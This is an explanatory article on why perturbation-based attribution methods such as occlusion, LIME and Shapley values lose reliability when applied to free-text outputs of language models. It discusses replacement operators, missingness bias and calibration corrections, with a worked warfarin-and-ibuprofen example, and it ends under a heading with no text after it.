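# Why perturbation-based explanations become unreliable for text generated by language models

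## How perturbation methods explain a label, and what changes when the output is text

A perturbation method explains a machine-learning model's output by changing parts of the input and measuring how the output changes. It requires only the ability to run the model again, so it suits neural networks too large to read directly and commercial models that outsiders can reach only through a paid interface. It usually gives each part of the input an attribution score, a number expressing how much that part influenced the output.

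Researchers built the best-known of these methods (occlusion, LIME and Shapley sampling) for models that return a number, especially classifiers, which assign an input to one of a fixed set of labels. Researchers can still run these methods on large language models, which return free text, but they must supply substitutes for several things a classifier provides automatically, and each substitute affects what the scores mean.

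*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing methods share one design and differ in three choices: how to remove a part of the input, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise each part's influence. The behaviour is easy to choose for a classifier, because it already returns a probability for each label.

### Scoring the words of a film review

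A classifier that returns the probability that a review is positive might return 0.70 for "Dull plot, superb acting" (all scores for this review are invented). The units, which the method either removes or keeps whole, are the four words.

Occlusion, or leave-one-out, removes one unit at a time and takes the drop in the score as that unit's attribution:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's score, $x$ the full review and $x_{\setminus i}$ the review without unit $i$.

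| Word removed | Probability of "positive" | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.90 | 0.70 − 0.90 = −0.20 |
| plot | 0.72 | 0.70 − 0.72 = −0.02 |
| superb | 0.15 | 0.70 − 0.15 = +0.55 |
| acting | 0.67 | 0.70 − 0.67 = +0.03 |

"Superb" carries the positive label, "dull" counts against it, and the nouns hardly matter.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, did this with real classifiers and sentences from film reviews, using the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label as the score. Negative scores were useful for finding errors. In the sentence "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", which human annotators had labelled negative, "revelatory" scored −0.90, meaning that removing the word brought the network closer to the correct label.

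Occlusion only ever tests a word against the rest of the full text. If a review praises the acting twice, removing either compliment may change little, and both then look unimportant. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, removes random sets of words instead. It records which words each altered review keeps as a string of ones and zeros $z$, runs the classifier on every version, and fits a linear model to the results:

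$$\min_{w} \sum_{z} \pi(z)\Big(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

The weight $\pi(z)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between the altered and the original review grows, so versions close to the original count for more. The parameter $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight shrinks. The fitted coefficients $w_i$ are the attribution scores. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit how many words can receive a score, to keep the explanation readable.

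If we keep "plot" and "acting" in place, the review has only four versions, and we can do the fit by hand. The weights below are round numbers chosen for the example.

| Adjectives kept | Probability of "positive" | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| dull, superb | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| superb | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| dull | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| neither | 0.50 | 0.1 |

The best weighted fit gives "superb" +0.52 and "dull" −0.23.

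The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Applied to text, it averages a unit's contribution over all combinations of the other units:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all units, $S$ a subset without unit $i$, and $v(S)$ the score when only the units in $S$ are present. In the table, "superb" adds 0.40 when "dull" is absent (from 0.50 to 0.90) and 0.55 when it is present (from 0.15 to 0.70), so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.475. The value for "dull" is −0.275. The two values sum to 0.20, the difference between the score for the full review (0.70) and the score without either adjective (0.50). The occlusion scores for the same two words sum to 0.35, which does not match that difference.

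That exact accounting is the main attraction of Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once: the contributions add up to the prediction, an absent feature gets a score of zero, and a feature's score never falls when its contribution to the model rises or stays the same. Computing them exactly requires running the model on every subset of the units. With 20 units there are 2²⁰ subsets, over a million, so practical versions sample some of them and estimate the rest.

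Even with only four numbers, the methods give the same word effects of different sizes, though they agree on the direction. They can still be very informative about classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a model that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the "Atheism" class. The model had learned a quirk of message headers, which could not be seen from its accuracy alone.

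### What the calculation takes for granted

Each of these calculations relies on four conditions that are easy to overlook in the film review.

- **A fixed label.** "Positive" is still one of the classifier's possible outputs however many words are missing, so every altered review has a score for the same thing.
- **A real-valued score.** The formulas subtract, average and fit numbers.
- **A repeatable output.** The same altered review gets the same score each time, so any change must come from the removal.
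- **A harmless way to remove a word.** The altered input should differ from the original only in lacking the information that the word carried.

Even for classifiers, it was doubtful that parts of an input could be removed harmlessly. Lundberg and Lee observed that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing inputs, so the missing parts have to be replaced with something. A review with words missing may also be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, in which case the model's output is unreliable. *Explainability for Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), describes models that stay highly confident when the reduced input has become nonsense. An ordinary classifier does meet the other three conditions by construction.

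### How a language model writes an answer

For example, a user might ask a chatbot about the blood thinner warfarin and the painkiller ibuprofen: "My grandmother is 82 and takes warfarin. Can she take ibuprofen for a sore knee?" The chatbot answers, "No. Ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding." All numbers given for this example are illustrative.

The model produces the answer one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. A sampling procedure picks one, the token joins the text, and the calculation starts again for the next position. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole response with the chain rule. For a prompt $x$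 and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens it is

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose the model gives "No" a probability of 0.80 as the first token, "It" 0.12 and "Yes" 0.03. Most runs will begin with "No", but a run that begins with "It" may continue "It depends on the dose", because the model generates each token based on the ones before it. The original answer has 11 tokens if each word and full stop counts as one. If each token had a probability of 0.80, the model would reproduce the exact answer in 0.80¹¹, or about 9%, of runs.

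Users can adjust how random the output is. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens the token probabilities, and top-p sampling restricts the choice to the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. Most applications deliberately keep some randomness.

### Where generation breaks the assumptions

The first difference is that generated text has no fixed label. If an analyst removes "and takes warfarin" from the prompt, the model might answer "Yes, for a few days, with food." That text doesn't include a score for the original answer, whereas a classifier's output always includes a score for "positive". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 5 × 10⁵¹ possible strings of 11 tokens, and the answer can change from any one to any other. An analyst can hold the original answer fixed and compute its probability under the shortened prompt, but the score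 then describes a text that the model might no longer write. This method also requires token probabilities, which Shilpika and colleagues note are easy to get from a model run locally but not from one behind a chatbot or a vendor's interface.

If the model writes a new answer each time, there is no score to compare either. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that language models "produce sequences, not scalars" and still lists attribution for large language models as largely an open problem. It names several possible targets, including the scores of individual tokens, the probability of the whole sequence and the correctness of the answer, and stresses that the choice matters. In the warfarin case, replacing "No" with "Yes" changes one word and reverses the advice, while "No. Taking both makes bleeding more likely" changes most of the words without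 changing the advice. Putting a number on the difference between two answers therefore requires deciding which differences count. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) calls a function that makes this decision a scalarizer.

When a language model samples its output, the same prompt can produce different answers, so a change after a removal may have nothing to do with the removal. Sampling can also make Shapley values add up to the wrong total. They normally add up correctly because the values of intermediate subsets enter the total with opposite signs and cancel. In the film review, the 0.15 for "dull" alone counts against "superb" and in favour of "dull". If a second evaluation of that text returned 0.20, and the calculation used 0.15 for "superb" and 0.20 for "dull", the two Shapley values would add up to 0.225 instead of the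 true difference of 0.20. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) prove in *llmSHAP* that the correct sum is not guaranteed when the draws are independent.

Removing words is more disruptive when the output is text, because a prompt is an instruction as well as evidence. Cutting "takes warfarin" leaves "My grandmother is 82 and. Can she take ibuprofen", which is ungrammatical. Cutting "and takes warfarin" leaves a fluent prompt but changes the question to one about a woman with no known medication. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes two further reactions that a film-review classifier does not have. A language model may refuse to respond to an odd-looking input, or it may fill the gap from what it learned in training, as when models still name a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word has been removed.

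Edits that preserve meaning can also change the answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 multiple-choice medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 chose a different answer in 14.9% of cases. Paraphrasing one sentence changed its answer in 14.1% of cases, and the difference between the two rates was too small to distinguish from chance. DeepSeek-R1 generates text, but the comparison covers only the option it chose, so the result is closer to classification than to free-form answers. It is still a reason to be cautious about any attribution based on a single edit.

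Generating text token by token adds a complication that classifiers don't have. The prompt can influence the word "bleeding" both directly and through the words the model has just written, "Ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of", which make "bleeding" likely on their own. A single score for "warfarin" in the prompt combines both effects.

### Influence on the text and faithfulness of the rationale

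The warfarin answer contains a verdict ("No") and a rationale, the sentence about bleeding. Two questions about it are easy to confuse: which parts of the prompt influenced the text, and whether the rationale correctly reports what led to the verdict. An attribution method addresses the first. The second requires testing the rationale, which is itself an explanation.

Suppose that removing the warfarin clause leaves the "No" in place in nearly every run, while removing "is 82 and" changes most answers to "Yes". The verdict would then depend on the patient's age rather than the warfarin, and the sentence about bleeding would misstate the model's reasons, even if it is medically sound. Suppose instead that "warfarin" gets the highest attribution score for the answer as a whole. That wouldn't show that the rationale is accurate either, since the word may score highly only because the answer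 repeats it, with no effect on the "No". To find out, an analyst has to score the verdict separately from the sentence that follows it.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, provide the standard terms. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. It can be one without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes is the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge would trust it without good reason.

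They also show why user studies cannot establish whether an explanation reflects how the model works. A system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it, because sensible-looking highlights would coincide with correct predictions, yet the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model works. Likewise, a heat map of attribution scores with "warfarin" in bright red looks right to anyone who knows the drug, but that is evidence only of plausibility.

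Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that rationales from language models are highly plausible but questionably faithful, partly because training favours coherent, helpful and agreeable text, and partly because the model writes the explanation by the same process as the answer, without access to a record of how it reached that answer. In the warfarin answer, "No" comes before the sentence about bleeding, so that sentence cannot have helped to produce it, and the model wrote the sentence with "No" already in the text. The sentence may still name the real reason, but its presence does not show that it does. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) also distinguishes explanations that justify an output from methods that isolate influential inputs.

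Rationales can still be useful. In experiments in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its own answers helped other models predict its behaviour. Researchers still have not settled how to measure faithfulness, though. They cannot observe the reasoning process directly, so they rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions from these tests can vary across tasks and models.

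### An early catalogue of the difficulties

*Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) is an early attempt to describe what goes wrong when researchers apply attribution methods to generated text. It lists 17 challenges in three groups.

| Group | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Building test data (6) | Choosing output tokens worth explaining; finding the input words that decide them; choosing a type of edit; choosing replacement words; separating an edit's direct effect on the explanation from its effect through the prediction; measuring how far the explanation moved |
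| Designing the explanation (4) | Randomness in the output; tokens that do not match words; information lost when scores become a keep-or-drop list of words; where to set the cut-off |
| Evaluating the explanation (7) | Incomplete knowledge of the correct explanation; deciding what counts as good enough; out-of-distribution inputs; comparing two explanations; deciding when a prediction has really changed; separating grammar from meaning; covering enough kinds of edit |

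In the warfarin answer, "no" and "bleeding" are worth explaining, whereas "of" follows almost automatically from "the risk". Tokenisation can also give two scores to what a reader sees as one word. Amara and colleagues give the example of a tokeniser that splits "Himalayas" into "Himal" and "ayas". They suggest averaging the two scores or treating the pieces as a single player in the Shapley calculation. They also note that a different random seed can change the sampled token, and with it the entire explanation, and that they knew of no earlier work on this problem.

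The catalogue is a position paper without experiments of its own, and it deals with the next token only. That restriction keeps it close to classification. A single next token is a label drawn from a very large fixed set, and the model assigns it a probability, so two of the classifier's conveniences survive. A whole answer has neither, and a method for whole answers needs several steps that the film review did not. On the warfarin prompt they run as follows:

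1. **Remove.** Split the prompt into units, such as "is 82" and "takes warfarin", and choose a replacement operator, the rule for making a unit absent: deletion, a mask or other text.
2. **Score the original answer.** Keep "No. Ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding." as a fixed label, and compute how probable it is under the altered prompt.
3. **Or generate again.** Let the model answer the altered prompt afresh, often enough to tell the effect of the removal from ordinary variation between runs.
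4. **Compare.** Reduce the difference between the old and new answers to one number.
5. **Divide credit.** Turn the numbers from many altered prompts into one attribution score per unit, by occlusion, a linear fit or Shapley values.
6. **Test the rationale.** Examine separately whether the sentence about bleeding reports what produced the "No".
7. **Check the scores.** Find out whether the units with high scores really do move the answer more than the others.

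## Why removing part of a prompt has no neutral form

Every attribution score compares the real input with an imagined one that lacks some part. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point out in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that people often present these scores without mentioning the imagined input, although a word can only be important in comparison with something else.

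In the warfarin prompt, "absent" could mean that the grandmother takes no medicine, that she takes one the user doesn't name, or that the user never mentions medicines, which leaves the chatbot to guess. A pharmacist would treat these as different situations, and a capable chatbot probably would too, so the score for "warfarin" depends on which meaning is chosen. The problem is barely noticeable in a film review, where removing "superb" just leaves less praise.

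### Seven ways to make "warfarin" absent

A model that only predicts the next token has no built-in way to skip a word. It continues whatever text it receives, including text that an analyst has deliberately altered.

| Replacement operator | What happens to "takes warfarin." | What the model has to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "takes." | A shorter, broken sentence |
| Placeholder token | "takes", a special symbol, "." | A sentence with a symbol that has some other job |
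| Zero embedding | "takes", a row of zeros, "." | A sentence with an input that matches no ordinary word |
| Attention masking | The word stays, but later tokens cannot draw on it | A sentence with a hidden gap |
| Averaging over likely fillers | "takes aspirin.", "takes vitamins." and so on | Many complete prompts, whose scores the analyst averages |
| Fluent infill | "takes vitamins." | One complete prompt with a new claim in it |
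| Empty string | Nothing remains of the prompt | No question at all |

Deletion is the simplest operator and works through any interface, but it can leave a sentence that breaks off after "takes". In ordinary text, that usually means someone made a typing error or lost a word. The model may guess the missing word or ask about it, and neither response shows how it would answer without the information. Deletion also shifts every later token to an earlier position, and a token's effect depends partly on its position.

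Placeholders worked better in older models. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned by predicting words hidden behind a mask token, so that token came to represent an unknown word. Models that write from left to right usually have no such token, so researchers use others. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) replaces question tokens with the padding token, which is normally used to make texts in a batch equally long. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) includes methods that replace whole sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, which normally mark where a text stops. In the middle of a prompt, such a token may signal that everything before it belongs to a different document. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) builds a baseline for a related gradient-based method by setting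 every token number to 0. That number belongs to the first token in the vocabulary, which in GPT-2, a language model from 2019, is the exclamation mark.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026) show in *ICE* that borrowed placeholders can work much worse than deletion. They had GPT-2 judge the sentiment of 100 film-review sentences, kept the words that an explanation ranked highest, and either deleted the rest or replaced them with an unknown-word token or padding. They then counted how often the kept words preserved more of the original score than an equal number of random words did. For explanations based on the model's attention weights, the rate was 59.8% with deletion, 12.9% with the unknown-word token and 13.4% with padding. They attribute the low rates with placeholders to degenerate outputs from the masked inputs. GPT-2 is an old model and the task was classification, but the explanations were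 the same in all three cases, and only the way of removing the other words differed.

Zeros are not a neutral replacement for a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. An input of zero contributes nothing in a simple linear model, but a language model is not linear, and a row of zeros can even resemble a real token. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) reports an audit of 291 open model repositories, of which 67 contained reachable tokens with embeddings close to zero. All 67 were among the 190 models that store their input and output tables separately. The audit traces these embeddings to weight decay, a training setting that keeps shrinking a model's parameters towards zero. The affected tokens include fragments of rare languages and unused chat tags. In such a model, replacing "warfarin" with zeros is similar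 to replacing it with a token that hardly appeared in the training data.

Attention masking comes closest to real removal. Tokens draw on one another through attention, and masking stops the other tokens from drawing on the chosen word. In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared masking with five alternatives on Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that answers questions about images. They used each method to remove the whole image from 100 yes/no questions, then measured the KL divergence between the resulting answer probabilities and those the model gave when it received only text. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

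| Operator | Distance from the text-only answer |
|---|---|
| Attention masking | 0.37 |
| Average embedding | 1.38 |
| Padding embedding | 1.45 |
| Black image | 2.72 |
| Blurred image | 3.14 |
| Grey image | 3.27 |

Even attention masking did not reach zero, so hiding the image was not quite the same as never supplying it. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues also gave each question a summary score that is higher when the text rather than the image drives the answer. All the operators ranked the questions in much the same order as attention masking did, with rank correlations of at least 0.947, but the scores themselves differed. For questions that the model answered wrongly, the average score was +0.181 with attention masking and −0.154 with average embeddings. The stable ranking is reassuring for comparisons between questions, but it does not show that the ranking of words within one prompt is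 equally stable.

In the warfarin prompt, attention masking still leaves "takes" without an object. It also requires control over the model's internal computation, which commercial interfaces do not normally offer.

### How much the choice changes the score

The remaining operators put other text in the gap. Averaging over likely fillers uses a second model to propose words $r$ for position $i$ and weights the resulting scores by how likely each word is:

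$$\bar f(x_{\setminus i}) = \sum_r q(r \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f(x_{i \to r})$$

Here $q$ is the second model's probability for a filler, and $x_{i \to r}$ is the prompt with that filler in place. A left-to-right model is a poor choice for computing $q$ because it predicts each word only from the text before it, so $q$ would not depend on the question about ibuprofen that follows.

Suppose that the chatbot begins its answer with "No" with the following invented probabilities. The score of "warfarin" is the drop from 0.80.

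| What the prompt says about medicines | Probability of "No" | Score of "warfarin" |
|---|---|---|
| "and takes warfarin" | 0.80 | |
| "and takes" | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Nothing (whole clause deleted) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "and takes aspirin" | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| "and takes vitamins" | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Average of aspirin and vitamins, equally likely | 0.50 | 0.30 |

An analyst could report that "warfarin" hardly matters or that it largely decides the answer, depending on which word replaces it, and the arithmetic would be correct either way. Replacing it with "aspirin" gives a low score because aspirin also raises the risk of bleeding when combined with ibuprofen, which is a new reason to answer no. Replacing it with "vitamins" gives a high score partly because this adds a new fact. A reader of "My grandmother is 82 and takes vitamins" is likely to conclude that she takes nothing stronger, which makes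 "Yes" more likely.

The average is not neutral either, because it depends on the model that proposes the fillers. If that model gave aspirin a probability of 0.8 and vitamins 0.2, the averaged probability of "No" would be 0.65 and the score of "warfarin" would fall from 0.30 to 0.15, even though the chatbot had not changed. Scores from ReAgent, a method for text generators that repeatedly replaces a token with plausible alternatives and measures the change in the next token's log probability, also depend on the model that proposes the replacements. Shilpika and colleagues therefore advise comparing attribution methods only under identical perturbations.

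### When the removed words set the task

Some removals change what the prompt asks for. Removing "ibuprofen" leaves "Can she take for a sore knee?", and the chatbot might recommend paracetamol. "No. Ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding" no longer answers the question, so its probability drops sharply and "ibuprofen" gets a high score. The score then mostly reflects the obvious fact that the user asked about ibuprofen.

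Removing instructions about the form of the answer causes the same problem. If a prompt ends with "Answer yes or no" and the analyst removes those words, the model may begin with "It" or "Generally" instead. The probability of "No" as the first token then falls, even if the model's advice is unchanged.

To avoid changing the task, researchers often leave the part of the prompt that specifies it intact. In four datasets that combine a query with a document, Hase and colleagues never replaced query tokens, because the query determines how the model should process the document. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues removed words from the question but kept the answer instruction and the chat formatting in every altered prompt. *Tracing the Evidence* also keeps the formatting fixed, but allows changes to the question tokens in one of its two settings.

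The division is easy when a dataset has separate fields for query and document, but not when the prompt is an ordinary message. "For a sore knee" is part of the question and also evidence that the grandmother needs short-term pain relief rather than, say, treatment for a fever. An analyst can hold the second sentence fixed and vary only the first. The resulting scores are easier to interpret, but they can't show whether the wording of the question made the chatbot more likely to answer "No".

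### The empty string as a starting point

Some methods also need a score for the input with everything removed. Shapley values, for example, divide the difference between the full input's score and this score among the parts of the input.

For a classification prompt, Basu and Chakraborty keep the instruction and leave the slot for the text blank. The model still prefers one label or the other, and this preference measures its bias before it has any evidence. They then express how much of the original prediction a set of words preserves:

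$$\frac{s(\text{kept words}) - s(\emptyset)}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\emptyset)}$$

In their example, the full review scores 0.78, two words alone score 0.72 and the blank prompt scores 0.50. The two words therefore preserve 0.22 of the full review's 0.28 gain over the blank prompt, or 79%. If the blank prompt had scored 0.65, they would preserve only 0.07 of 0.13, or 54%, even though the classifier's scores for the full review and the two words would be unchanged.

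A chatbot that receives an empty message might offer a greeting. The probability that it begins with "No" is close to zero, so an attribution method would have nearly the full 0.80 to distribute, including credit for the user having asked a question at all. If the analyst keeps "Can she take ibuprofen for a sore knee?" and removes only the first sentence, the starting probability might be 0.30, which leaves 0.50 to distribute. The second baseline is usually more useful, but it is a complete request about a woman of unknown age and health rather than an empty input.

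### The out-of-distribution argument

Many researchers had warned that removal produces out-of-distribution inputs before Hase and colleagues asked exactly why this is a problem. Hase and colleagues argue that when an analyst replaces some words and a particular trained model's output changes, the replacement is unambiguously the cause. They therefore find it too weak to complain, as many had, that nobody can tell whether a drop in the score came from the missing information or from the strangeness of the input. Asking what the model would have done if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model with different training data.

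Their own argument concerns what people take an explanation to mean. It has five steps:

1. An importance score depends on the model's output for an altered input.
2. The altered input usually contains something that the model did not meet in training, such as a mask token in a text classifier.
3. The training data therefore did not teach the model how to treat it. The output depends largely on the assumptions built into the model, on its random starting weights and on training settings.
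4. People expect an importance score to reflect how the model learned to use words as evidence for or against a decision.
5. The score therefore partly conveys something other than what people expect. Hase and colleagues call this social misalignment, a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

They illustrate the argument with a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain its output for "superb", an analyst replaces the word with a mask token. Since each input is a single word, every explanation compares the classifier's output for that word with its output for a lone mask, and no training example influenced that second output. Suppose two training runs, identical except for their random starting weights, both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If the first run gives the mask 0.50 and the second gives it 0.80, "superb" scores 0.45 in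 the first and 0.15 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

The argument depends mostly on steps 3 and 4. It applies to the usual reading of these scores, in which a high score means that the model learned to rely on the word. Someone who wants to predict how a specific model reacts to damaged input has no reason to object to the influence of its starting weights, because they are part of that model.

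### Five operators compared on classifiers

Hase and colleagues then used model accuracy to estimate how unfamiliar different operators make an input to the model. They trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on two classification tasks, using ten random seeds. In SNLI the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in SST-2 it judges the sentiment of film-review sentences. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens, using the same selection for every operator.

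Attention masking and the mask token did best. The table shows the largest margin by which the better of the two beat the third-best operator.

| Model and task | Largest lead, in percentage points of accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 1.61 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 2.42 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 5.48 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 4.72 |

Some operators did much worse. With BERT on SST-2, zero embeddings were up to 10.45 points less accurate than the mask token. Averaging over likely fillers produces the most natural text, but its accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best operator. One likely reason is that when most of a sentence is removed, the fillers form a new sentence with its own sentiment. Accuracy can then fall because the fillers changed the sentiment, so it measures strangeness less directly for this operator than for the others.

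Their remedy was to add, for each training example, a copy with the original label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. With BERT on SNLI, this raised accuracy on altered inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between operators. The largest remaining difference they report was 2.23 points, between attention masking and zero embeddings with 80% of the tokens removed. Across six datasets, the extra training lowered accuracy on normal inputs by only 0.7 points on average.

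This is strong evidence for small classifiers, and the extra work is modest if the analyst is training the model anyway. It is less helpful for explaining a model already in use, because retraining produces a different model. Basu and Chakraborty make this objection to F-Fidelity, a later method that also adapts the model to altered inputs. They argue that an audit should examine the model people actually use.

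### Whether the argument carries over to large language models

All of these results come from classifiers trained on a fairly narrow set of complete sentences. A large language model is trained on a huge amount of web text, which includes typos, headlines, cut-off sentences and badly scanned pages. "My grandmother is 82 and takes. Can she take ibuprofen" is probably not very unusual input for such a model. Step 2 of the argument is therefore weaker for deletion than it was in 2021. It still holds for zero embeddings and for padding tokens in unusual places, since neither occurs in ordinary text.

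Deletion is not neutral even if the model was trained on many broken sentences, because it has also learned what tends to follow them, such as a request for clarification or a guess at the missing word. Its response to "takes." may therefore reflect training rather than random starting weights, but it shows how the model handles incomplete messages, not how it uses the fact about warfarin.

Repeating the original test on a large model would take a lot of compute, because the model would have to be trained several times from different starting weights. Testing whether removal pushes outputs in a consistent direction, which is one consequence of the argument, takes less. Jain, Salman and colleagues named this effect missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022). When they blacked out square patches of photographs, an image classifier increasingly answered "maze", "crossword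 puzzle" or "carton", apparently in response to the pattern of black squares. Explanations from LIME were also unstable. When the patches changed colour, the regions that LIME ranked highest agreed little more than randomly chosen regions would.

Jain and colleagues assumed that the problem belonged mainly to images, since words are easy to remove from sentences. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, also studied it in text. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, multiple-choice medical questions in which they had replaced words with the string "UNKWORDS". They compared how often the model chose each option before and after the replacement:

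$$\text{bias} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{option frequencies, altered inputs} \,\|\, \text{option frequencies, original inputs}\big)$$

If a model chose two options equally often on the original questions but chose the first 80% of the time on altered ones, the bias would be about 0.19. The bias would be zero if the model only became less certain, without favoring either option.

A consistent shift in the model's output adds the same error to every word's attribution score. Suppose that any damage to the warfarin prompt makes the chatbot more cautious and lowers the probability of "No" by 0.10 in favour of "Could you clarify". Occlusion then adds 0.10 to the score of every word, including "sore". An irrelevant word looks mildly important, and words that count against the answer may score near zero. Sridhar and colleagues also warn that a developer could deliberately exploit a model's behaviour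 on altered inputs to hide its use of race or gender from an explanation method.

### Correcting the output instead of the input

Sridhar and colleagues propose to leave both the model and the operator alone and to correct the resulting scores. Their method, MCal, works on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For an altered input with logits $z$, it computes

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

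and chooses $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction matches, as often as possible, the model's prediction on the original input. The fitting problem is convex, meaning that it has no inferior local solutions in which the search could get stuck. Because the bias grows or shrinks with the amount of missing text, they recommend a separate correction for each share of removed words.

Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal consistently reduced missingness bias and often did better than retraining the model or changing its architecture. Simple replacement methods gave inconsistent results. Their evidence that MCal also improves LIME and Shapley explanations comes from brain scans, so for text they showed less bias but not better explanations. MCal's target is also debatable, because it pulls the model's answers on altered inputs back towards the original answer, even when that answer depended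 on the removed words.

MCal has only 20 numbers to fit when there are four answer options, but a full matrix for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have 2.5 billion. Sridhar and colleagues recommend simpler versions for such cases and acknowledge the risk of overfitting. Many commercial interfaces also do not supply the logits required for MCal.

ReCalX, which Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) introduced in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, makes a gentler correction. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy: of all the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. ReCalX divides the logits by a number $T$ that depends on the share of the input that is missing:

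$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If the logits of two options differ by 2, the preferred option has a probability of 0.88. If the model is overconfident when half the input is missing, ReCalX might set $T = 2$ for such inputs, which lowers the probability to 0.73. The order of the options never changes. Decker and colleagues chose the values of $T$ using 200 labelled examples, with ten altered versions of each example at every level of removal.

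They connect calibration with attribution through a formula for how much a set of units $S$ improves a model's predictions, compared with having every unit perturbed:

$$v(S) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\emptyset)}_{\text{bias of the baseline}} + \underbrace{I(f_S; Y)}_{\text{information about the label}} - \underbrace{CE(f_S)}_{\text{calibration error}}$$

$P_Y$ is the overall frequency of each label, $f_\emptyset$ is the model's output with everything removed, and $f_S$ is its output with only $S$ intact. An ideal measure of importance would contain only the middle term. The first term gives a useful definition of a neutral baseline for classifiers, which is that the predicted probabilities should equal the label frequencies when everything is removed.

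ReCalX reduced an image classifier's worst calibration error across levels of removal from 0.262 to 0.008 when regions were blacked out, whereas ordinary recalibration on intact images raised it to 0.306. On a dataset about electricity prices, retraining the model without the three features that the corrected explanations ranked highest increased its error by 33%, compared with 24% for the three that the original explanations ranked highest. An earlier paper by Decker and colleagues, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), also found that corrected explanations of images agreed better with the regions that people look at, which is evidence of plausibility.

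The theory is less useful for individual explanations. Decker and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the mean squared difference between an actual explanation and an ideally calibrated one is at most twice the worst calibration error plus $\sqrt{8\log(1/\delta)}$. At 95% confidence, the second term alone is about 4.9. Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their mean squared difference cannot exceed 4, and the bound does not exclude any possible value.

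Decker and colleagues tested ReCalX on images and tables, not on text. Free-form answers would pose a more basic problem, because calibration requires a set of possible labels and a correct one for each example. The warfarin question has many acceptable answers in different words, and there are no reference frequencies for how often each should appear when the prompt is missing.

### A trained symbol for missing information

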